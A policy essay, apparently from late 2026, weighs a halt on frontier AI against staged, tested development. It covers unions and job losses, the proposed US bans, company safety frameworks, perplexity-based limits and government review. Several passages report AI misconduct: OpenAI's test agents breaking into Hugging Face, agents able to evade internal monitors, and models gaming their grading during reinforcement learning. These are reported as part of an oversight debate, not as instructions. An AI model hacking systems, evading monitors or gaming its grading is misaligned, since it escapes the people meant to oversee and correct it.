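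The method assumes that if software can do three quarters of a bookkeeper's tasks, three quarters of bookkeepers will lose their jobs. In practice, a firm might give its bookkeepers other work, win more customers by charging less, or take years to buy the software. The total also leaves out any new jobs. The ratings are GPT-4.1's guesses about future machines, including robots that would displace 40% of home health aides. GPT-4.1 is much weaker than the models of late 2026, so it may well have underestimated what AI can do in an office, but using a better model would not fix the assumption that jobs disappear in proportion to the tasks machines can do.

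The staff wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called the result one potential future. The 97 million figure is a rough guess at how much work machines might be able to do, and a poor guide to how many people will lose their jobs. The staff also did not propose a halt. Their remedies included a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a robot tax, and rules giving workers at least 20% of large companies' stock.

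### What trade unions ask for

Most American unions also ask for less than a halt. AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a statement of principles, calls for employers to negotiate the adoption of AI with their workers, and for workers to get advance notice, income support and proper retraining if jobs are cut. The federation also wants humans to review automated decisions about hiring, pay and firing, and unions to have a role in publicly funded AI research. Resolution 7 attacks "Big Tech billionaires" and demands a stronger safety net, but its section on AI does not call for a halt to development. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, says workers are not against technology. "What we are is anti-greed," she said, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*.

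These demands mostly concern adoption, and even there the insurer could still automate its claims desk after bargaining with its clerks.

The moratorium has split the unions. About half a dozen union leaders stood beside Sanders at an event in April, but only two explicitly supported a slowdown, Bloomberg Law reported. National Nurses United has endorsed the bill. Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, says "we got to slow down", though her union has not formally endorsed the bill. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers also stood with Sanders, but her union wants safeguards and does not back the moratorium. The federation has also accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for a centre that trains teachers to use AI, according to Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*.

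Construction unions oppose a halt. The electricians' union has urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against one. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports that data centres provide at least half of the working hours at the union's Washington-area branch. E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* reported that union opposition also helped defeat bills to regulate data centres in Illinois and Pennsylvania.

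Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Levy that if his members refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built". He is probably right, since a trade survey suggests that only about a third of data centre construction is unionised. That is an argument against a boycott by one union, but a law would stop non-union builders as well.

Office workers have more to fear from the AI that runs in data centres. Tyler Turner, the president of the office employees' union, has called on all of labour to unite against data centre construction, Mills Rodrigo reports. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests a compromise in which construction unions use their position to demand job protection and a share of the profits from AI companies. That could help office workers without a moratorium, if construction workers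 were willing to risk their own contracts for them.

The split complicates the fairness argument, because a halt would impose losses on electricians and pipefitters who never agreed to them, for the sake of clerks and accountants. Supporters can say that construction jobs end when the building is finished, while automation might shrink whole occupations permanently. But by their own principle, supporters would owe the construction workers compensation too, and the bill offers those workers only good terms on whatever gets built after the halt.

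### A ban built on anger over job losses

Some people who want a halt for safety reasons hope that job losses will create the political pressure for it. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, two philosophers at the University of Oslo, give the fullest version of this idea in *Automation and Its Discontents*. They want a long-lasting international ban on frontier AI research because they think advanced AI might destroy humanity, but they doubt that warnings about this danger will ever persuade enough people.

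Sterri and Skjelbred start from a proposal by three other philosophers, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, to let AI accidents happen and use the alarm to win a ban. They object that it is hard to justify allowing serious accidents for an uncertain benefit. Companies could pass off a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one might come too late. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was too powerful to stop, and so give no warning.

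Mass unemployment would be harder to explain away. It would also lead unions, which have members in many countries, and perhaps small businesses that AI threatens to ruin, to support a freeze on AI. Workers would demand it to protect their jobs, and it would protect humanity as a side effect.

The plan depends on job losses coming fast. If they come slowly, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," Sterri and Skjelbred write. They therefore suggest that people who want a ban might for now have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income.

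They admit that this is ethically dubious, but argue that society already lets firms replace workers for profit. They also admit that mass unemployment could produce authoritarian governments or make skilled people more willing to commit atrocities. Workers would be unlikely to trust allies who had helped automate their jobs, so one group would have to speed up automation while another organised the backlash. Whether the groups could keep this secret from the public, as the plan requires, is "an open question" in the paper.

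The deeper weakness is that money can remove this kind of pressure. The Moratorium Act makes protecting workers a condition for ending the halt, but under the Oslo plan, protecting workers would prevent the halt because the anger would fade. An AI industry facing a ban would have strong reason to pay for generous compensation, and most workers would have good reason to accept it. This would resolve the labour concern without making AI any safer.

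The unions' behaviour in 2026 gives the plan little support so far. Even the unions most worried about AI mostly ask for the kind of protection that Sterri and Skjelbred want safety campaigners to oppose. The plan has not been fully tested, because the sudden mass unemployment they have in mind has not happened. Accidents have had more political effect than Sterri and Skjelbred expected. The July breach of Hugging Face put nobody out of work, yet it led many people in the AI industry to favour a slowdown.

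A ban triggered by job losses might also come too late to stop a system from escaping during testing. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors won't fund very capable models unless earlier ones make money, so automation should spread before AI becomes dangerous. But a company can earn a great deal from software and research tools without causing mass unemployment, and some of the models in the July breach had not yet been released to anyone.

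The plan would also treat workers in the way the labour argument condemns. Clerks would lose their jobs, without having agreed to it, so that everyone else could benefit, while the plan's creators worked to keep the clerks from being compensated.

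## The case against restriction

A halt would also harm people who had not agreed to it, including patients waiting for a treatment that better AI might find and small firms hoping to compete with larger ones. Opponents of restriction have several largely independent arguments, so someone who expects little from AI in medicine may still doubt that a government can decide what people may invent.

### The benefits a halt would delay

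The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a science and technology policy think tank, objected to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on the day its sponsors announced it. ITIF (2026) argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research and lower costs for families. Its president, Daniel Castro, called these benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks "speculative".

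How many of these benefits a halt would delay depends on which kind of AI produces them. Many useful results come from specialised models trained for one task on one kind of data, rather than from frontier models.

Hurricane forecasting needs only specialised models. Google DeepMind's weather model now predicts storms three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). An extra day can give a town enough time to evacuate. DeepMind's 2023 weather model, GraphCast, trained for about four weeks on 32 chips. That is at most about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly 500 times below the level at which the Act's pause would begin. The newer model may have needed more, but it could have used many times as many operations and still stayed below that level.

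Protein design is a mixed case. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) showed that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). But specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, and biologists were already designing proteins with such models. One of the largest, ESM3, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the Act's threshold.

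Two recent mathematical results needed frontier AI. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's general-purpose model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours in September. Specialised systems had achieved far less. DeepMind's best ones reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils.

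A halt to frontier training alone would therefore have done no harm to hurricane forecasting, little so far to protein design, and a great deal to mathematics. The cheapest model produced the most immediate public benefit of the three. Representative Greg Casar, one of the Act's sponsors, relies on this kind of distinction when he says the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call.

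Opponents reasonably answer that nobody knows in advance which diseases specialised models will help treat. Finding a drug involves reading thousands of papers, choosing a target, planning experiments and working out why they failed, and a protein model does only one part of that. General models can also write the code for new specialised ones. A halt that left today's frontier models in use would preserve much of this help, but would lose whatever more their successors could do. Judging by 2026, that loss could be large, though the number of lives involved would have to be estimated separately.

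A limit on compute would affect more research than a limit on frontier training, because weather and biology models run on the same chips as chatbots. Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence also dislike data centre moratoriums. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for governments to prohibit superintelligence directly, because stopping domestic construction constrains only one part of its supply chain.

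When Sanders proposed his data centre moratorium in March, the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) disputed his assumption that the gains from AI will go to the owners of technology companies. It argued that without subsidies, "AI companies profit when we profit," because customers buy a service only if it is worth more to them than its price. If a shopkeeper would pay $60 a month for help with her accounts and gets it for $20, she gains $40 that appears in no company's profits.

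That is true of the shopkeeper, but the clerks an insurer replaces are not the customer. Their loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than whoever made the decision. The argument shows that ordinary people gain from AI, which Sanders understates, but not that the people who lose from it are among those who gain.

Other critics challenge the premises of the case for a ban. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* disputes that anyone can measure intelligence objectively and compare machines with people, and that AI is close to improving itself without limit. Supporters of a halt don't need either claim to make their case. AI can do harm whether or not its intelligence can be measured, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR also found that AI was greatly accelerating research at Anthropic, which would matter even if the acceleration eventually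 stopped.

### Whether the Act bans AI already in use

A ban would do much more harm if it also removed models that people already use. Reason claims that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do this, but whether it would depends on which part of the Act one reads.

The summary that Sanders and Casar published in early September counts AI that merely matches people as superintelligence, and a frontier model could plausibly meet that definition already. Axios reported that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term usually applied to AI that equals people at most intellectual work. The definition in the bill that the sponsors introduced three weeks later is narrower, Stan reported, because it requires a system to beat human performance in most domains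 or tasks. Whether today's models do so is debatable, partly because the answer depends on whether they are compared with specialists or average people.

But the Act's ban on precursor traits is broader. It defines such a trait as any that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including for internal use. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release attributed both abilities to today's models.

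The charge is therefore correct for frontier models. The July incidents demonstrated the hacking, and METR's findings at Anthropic are good evidence of the acceleration. The list may even cover some specialised models, because it includes the capacity to "uplift" the design of chemical or biological weapons. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that a model for finding medicines could propose 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX, in less than six hours.

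Supporters can reply that a safety law should cover models that have broken into other people's computers. The new department might also let a model survive in a safer form by having the model's dangerous capabilities removed. That could work for hacking, but it is harder to see how it would work for AI research, where the dangerous capability is mostly ordinary skill at programming and mathematics. A model without that skill would be of little use to Alpöge or to a company that needs its billing software repaired.

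The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness is a common standard in criminal law, but it usually means ignoring a known risk of something fairly definite, such as a death. An engineer would have to judge whether a model has a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and could go to prison for ignoring the risk that it does.

Legislators could solve part of the problem by exempting models already in use, or by specifying how much of the research a system must do without human direction before the ban applies. Casar said in November that he wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress and hopes for some Republican support. When an interviewer asked how it would work, he referred to the existing Act, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

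### Railways, factories and computers

Opponents also appeal to economic history. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* credits American wealth to people who invested in railways, factories and computers to enrich themselves and also benefited others. Many of these technologies destroyed occupations. The share of American workers in farming has fallen from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2%, yet the country did not end up with mass unemployment. If a government had blocked tractors until every farmhand had a secure future, it might have kept millions of people in poorly paid work and made food more expensive for everyone else.

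But the transitions could be very long. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the following 60 years, wages grew faster than output. Workers as a group eventually shared in the gains, but many of the handloom weavers whom the power loom impoverished had died by then.

Supporters of a halt draw the opposite lesson from the weavers. They argue that a country far richer than Britain was in 1800 can afford to treat displaced workers better, and that it should arrange to do so before AI takes their jobs. This argument supports a halt only if workers would not be compensated without one.

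Supporters of restriction doubt that displaced workers will find comparable jobs elsewhere, as farmhands did in factories and offices. This prediction deserves some suspicion, because earlier generations made it about their own machines and were wrong. But frontier models do a wider range of tasks than any of those machines did.

A list of railways, factories and computers also leaves out technologies that people regret, such as asbestos insulation and leaded petrol. History provides good evidence that AI will make countries richer, much weaker evidence that wages will keep up, and almost no evidence about a system that might escape human control.

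### The freedom to do research

Some critics would accept a pause but reject a ban on principle. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026) writes that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and certainly needs an AI agency. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, said the same to the US Senate in 2023. He opposes the Act because he thinks a "permanent, unilateral ban" on research goes too far.

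The argument for free inquiry is that nobody can judge the value of an idea before someone has had it, so an authority that forbids a line of research has to decide in ignorance. This argument does not depend on the research having any particular benefit. If a ban is a mistake, it also prevents the research that would show this. For example, if superintelligence could be built safely, a permanent ban might stop researchers from finding out how.

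American law protects part of this freedom. In the 1990s, the US government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, which in practice included publishing the code online. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption code for his students, sued. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

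The ruling more clearly protects publishing a method for training models than running that method on 100,000 chips. Societies that value free inquiry already limit what scientists do in their research. A virologist may write about how a virus spreads between people, but she needs permission to make a more contagious one, and she cannot test it on anyone without their consent. Supporters of a halt want to treat large training runs the same way, as acts that can endanger bystanders.

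This answer is sufficient for a pause on frontier training, which leaves people free to think, publish and experiment with smaller models. It is weaker for the Act, whose ban on funding or possessing a system with a precursor trait would affect far more than the largest companies. A university group studying how a frontier model deceives people, for example, needs a model that can deceive them. The ban on automating "artificial intelligence research" also seems to cover automated safety research.

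### Governments as judges of inventions

A halt also requires officials to decide which technologies are too dangerous, and they have often decided badly. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament did not free light vehicles from these limits until 1896. American export rules on encryption did longer-lasting harm by leading companies to build deliberately weak encryption into software sold abroad. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

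The Trump administration has made a version of this argument its policy. In early September, every G20 member endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise governments to apply each sector's existing rules to AI rather than create new regulators. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios hosted the talks. Kratsios said that policymakers should not treat every new technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem", according to Forkast.

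President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI at the United Nations in September and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. He also proposed calling AI "superintelligence", because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. Cappelletti (2026) noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Trump's resistance to more oversight puts him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Musk. ITIF shares Trump's concern that a unilateral ban would give China an advantage.

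Existing regulators can handle the insurer's claims system, since insurance departments already examine how companies treat claims. They are less able to handle an unreleased model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test inside OpenAI, and no sector regulator oversees such tests. Casar adds that letting companies set limits according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

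Governments have also banned technologies successfully. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they phased out chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and aerosol gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers found substitutes. But by then chemists had explained how the gases destroyed ozone, and a hole had opened over Antarctica. Officials seem to do better when they ban something with measurable harm than when they must predict what an invention will become. This is a stronger objection to the vague parts of the Act, such as "could lead to", than to a rule that names a specific danger and a way to test for it.

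### Whether a halt would protect the leading firms

A halt might also help the companies it is meant to restrain. If nobody may use more than 10^25 operations to train a model, a company that already owns a model above that limit can keep selling it, while no newcomer may build a rival. A moratorium on data centres similarly makes existing centres more valuable. If companies must submit plans and win a charter once a pause ends, this requirement costs a start-up proportionally more than OpenAI. Some critics of the industry who favour regulation, such as Karpf, have a similar worry.

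Supporters reply that the industry is already concentrated, because few companies can pay for a frontier training run. A halt might narrow the gap if smaller companies kept improving their methods. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after a two-year pause, a run just under the limit would produce a model as good as one that had needed eight times as much computation at the start. But the same progress would let everyone build increasingly powerful systems below the limit, so the halt would become less effective as the gap narrowed.

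The leading companies' chief executives have asked for oversight, but this is ambiguous evidence, since they would do so whether they wanted to keep out competitors or were frightened. None has asked for the Act, with its corporate death penalty, and it is hard to see how the companies would profit from it as written. If its ban on precursor traits removed their current models from the market, they would have no lead to protect, and their customers would lose the models too. Exempting those models would avoid that loss but give the companies a market that no newcomer could enter until the pause ended.

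## The case for going ahead by stages, with a test before each

Many people in the AI industry reject both a halt and unrestricted development, because both treat all frontier models as equally risky. A model that can break into a power company's network needs far more supervision than one that can only write letters. On this view, a company may move to the next stage once it has evidence that its safeguards will handle whatever the next model can do.

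Supporters also doubt that a complete halt would work. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. Going by stages reserves the strictest precautions for the models that need them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise advises developers to save any pause for late in the process.

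The approach works only if the tests detect danger and somebody can stop a company whose model fails them.

### Safety frameworks written by the companies

By the end of 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, which set out how they look for catastrophic risks and what they will do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how a good one works. The company first decides how much risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses a measure of danger and a measure of how well its safeguards work, and sets the level the safeguards must reach if the danger reaches a certain level.

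Suppose a company worries that criminals will use its model for cyberattacks. It could build 50 imitation company networks and set its capability threshold at breaking into ten of them without human help. If a model reaches this threshold, the company must show, for example, that its filters stop 99% of the attack requests its own testers can think up, and that a criminal gang could not steal the model and run it without the filters. If it can't show this, it should stop developing or releasing the model until it can. The threshold should be well below the level that would be dangerous, because a model's abilities can jump between tests.

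In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve existing frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap to a full score without new science. The scores are based on what companies wrote down, and a company may behave better or worse than that.

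The promises to pause were among the vaguest parts. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. A company can keep a promise to consider pausing without ever pausing. All twelve also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

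Several companies judge their own risk by comparison with competitors. If each company may release a dangerous model because its rival's is just as dangerous, both can release models that neither would have released alone. For loss of control, which worries supporters of a halt most, companies mostly listed research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had.

### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

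Anthropic used to make a firmer promise than most. Earlier versions of its policy defined capability levels, set the safeguards each required, and committed the company to pausing if it fell short, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with a more flexible system based on a public roadmap and regular risk reports. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary.

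The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. That is a fair defence of its honesty, but it also means the promise was weakest in a close race, when the public would most need it.

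Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now includes recommendations for the whole industry that pair capability thresholds with stronger safeguards. One of the company's thresholds covers AI that greatly speeds up AI research, whether Anthropic has observed the speed-up or only expects it. This ability could lead to recursive self-improvement, and the evidence for it grew quickly during 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. On November 5, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

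Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A good framework requires acting on forecasts, because a company that waits for proof will often find it only after training the dangerous model. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, which makes Anthropic's statement somewhat more credible.

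Anthropic kept developing stronger models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that Anthropic published figures on December 4 for three unreleased models, and that the latest, from November, was a marked advance on Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. On the same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for measures that all the leading companies could share, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

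The threshold therefore warned the public but caused no slowdown that outsiders could see. Under the pre-2026 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if it lacked the required safeguards, but the current policy mainly requires it to explain why it thinks the risk is acceptable.

### Limits that companies agree on together

A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Constantin reported that OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI wants rivals to accept the same limits so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

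Altman and Brockman set out two principles on November 30. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. They also want companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They propose measuring how far a model has advanced by its perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ".

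Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model repeatedly guesses the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token a probability. Researchers then take the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average over all *N* tokens:

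log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

This number is also called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it one half would have 0.69.

OpenAI measures its models on its internal source code, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which means they typically gave the right token a probability of about 37% and 40%, respectively. A later model, at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50%, but he does not know what they will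 be.

One of the best reasons to use a general measure such as a model's loss is that it may be a sign of new abilities that nobody has thought to test, whereas a test of hacking ability detects only hacking. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, admits that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify it. He proposes that companies commit to staying above a certain loss until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects those monitors to become less reliable.

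In his December 4 reply, Kaplan praised the publication and released Anthropic's own loss figures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the details.

The first drawback is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but on the capability index that Kaplan uses, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). An agreement among the companies never to go below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As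 Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more useful.

Kaplan also warns that developers can change the loss by changing how they train or evaluate a model, for example by splitting text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of the probabilities add up to 40 for each. If one model splits the passage into 40 tokens and the other into 50, the first has a loss of 1.0 and the second 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a naive common limit sooner. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and it is, because researchers can divide by the number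 of characters instead. It is harder to compare companies that each test on their own private code.

The last drawback, and the most serious for safety, is that a limit on loss would encourage companies to get their gains from reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning is also the stage in which models can learn to game their grading.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also mentioned "other measurements", so the two companies are closer than the exchange suggests. But the alternatives also have problems. In November, METR staff reported that models' skills in AI research are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

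Some supporters of a pause prefer to limit compute. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue that capability tests miss unknown kinds of failure, while regulators can count computation before a dangerous model exists. They would have experts lower the limit whenever a model matched earlier performance with less computation. The limit would need to fall quickly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took much less, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com). President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked, required developers to report only training runs above that level.

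The largest gap in OpenAI's proposal is the lack of practical detail. Constantin reported that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The education writer Stephen Downes called OpenAI's essay a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is harsh on a first proposal, but it will remain accurate until somebody sets a numerical limit.

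Even under a well-chosen limit on models, companies could continue their research. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects that they would keep discovering better methods while they waited. Progress could then jump when the limit rose or someone stole the methods. Stein-Perlman would instead cap the compute companies use, or require a delay before they deploy a model.

### Government review before release

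The Trump administration has come closest to making companies wait for approval, although President Trump says he will not slow AI down. In June 2026 he signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any licensing requirement.

On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic returned them to the market on July 1. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. Whatever the order calls the process, a company that has seen a rival lose its best products for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to get permission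 first.

This is the only arrangement so far in which a government has taken a frontier model off the market, but it lacks a published test. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported. Companies can't prepare for a test without knowing the pass mark, and the public can't judge whether officials apply it evenly.

Anthropic has drafted a more formal system in a confidential bill that it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws, and model evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill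 already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Requiring a court's agreement would protect companies from officials who act on a whim or a grudge. But it would also put the burden of proof on the government, whereas supporters of a halt want to put it on developers. The word "imminent" makes that burden heavier. If a model behaves well in every test and its developer can't explain why, a government lawyer would struggle to show that disaster is close, even if nobody could show that the model was safe. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act goes to the other extreme by requiring federal approval of AI products before release.

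Unlicensed evaluators are a risk if companies can choose whom to hire. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could choose whichever agency was most generous. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Licensing does not guarantee honesty, but it lets a regulator revoke the licence of an evaluator that is dishonest.

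### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees would have access much like that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

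Access of this kind has already led to fixes. Before OpenAI's November agreements, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade the monitors, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI now monitors all of these runs for its most capable models. An outside regulator reviewing a finished model would probably have missed this problem, because it arose during training.

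Bank examiners work for the government, which can fine a bank or order it to change, while METR's staff can only publish what they find. Anthropic has already shown how much of that it is willing to redact, though METR did keep the right to disclose when redactions affected its conclusions, so readers at least know that evidence is missing. Enforcement power also has to be used to be effective. The Federal Reserve's examiners had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Fed's own review found that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

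### Who decides, and what a company risks

The arrangements differ most in what they would cost a company that ignored them.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What triggers action | What a company loses by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | The company | Results of its own tests or forecasts | Reputation, and in some places a fine |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Not settled | Perplexity and other measurements | Nothing specified |
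| US review before release | Federal officials | Not public | Possibly the right to sell the model |
| Anthropic's bill | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | The right to release the model |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, after hearing the evaluators | Whatever the evaluators find | Reputation |

California's law SB-53 makes large frontier developers publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, less than a hundredth of what a frontier training run can cost. Stelling and colleagues write that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can also avoid breaking its framework by writing a vague one. The European Union can fine companies much more, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, for breaking its rules on general-purpose models.

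### Companies that mark their own work

Critics of staged development object that it leaves AI companies to write and grade their own tests. A similar arrangement failed in aviation. American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, including for the software that later caused two crashes and killed 346 people.

AI companies can reasonably argue that they should test their own models, because their staff understand them best and a regulator without access to internal systems would barely know the product it was testing. Aviation regulators rely on manufacturers' engineers for the same reason. This expertise justifies letting a company run the tests, but not letting it choose the pass mark or decide what happens when a model fails.

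Pachocki appears to accept much of this. In a September essay he argued that work on alignment and monitoring is not advanced enough for companies to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Mink in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. He wants voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. The best parts of the existing arrangements could be combined so that companies run the tests, evaluators with METR's level of access check and publish the results, and a regulator with a public standard has the power to stop a release or a training run. Nobody has yet built such a system.

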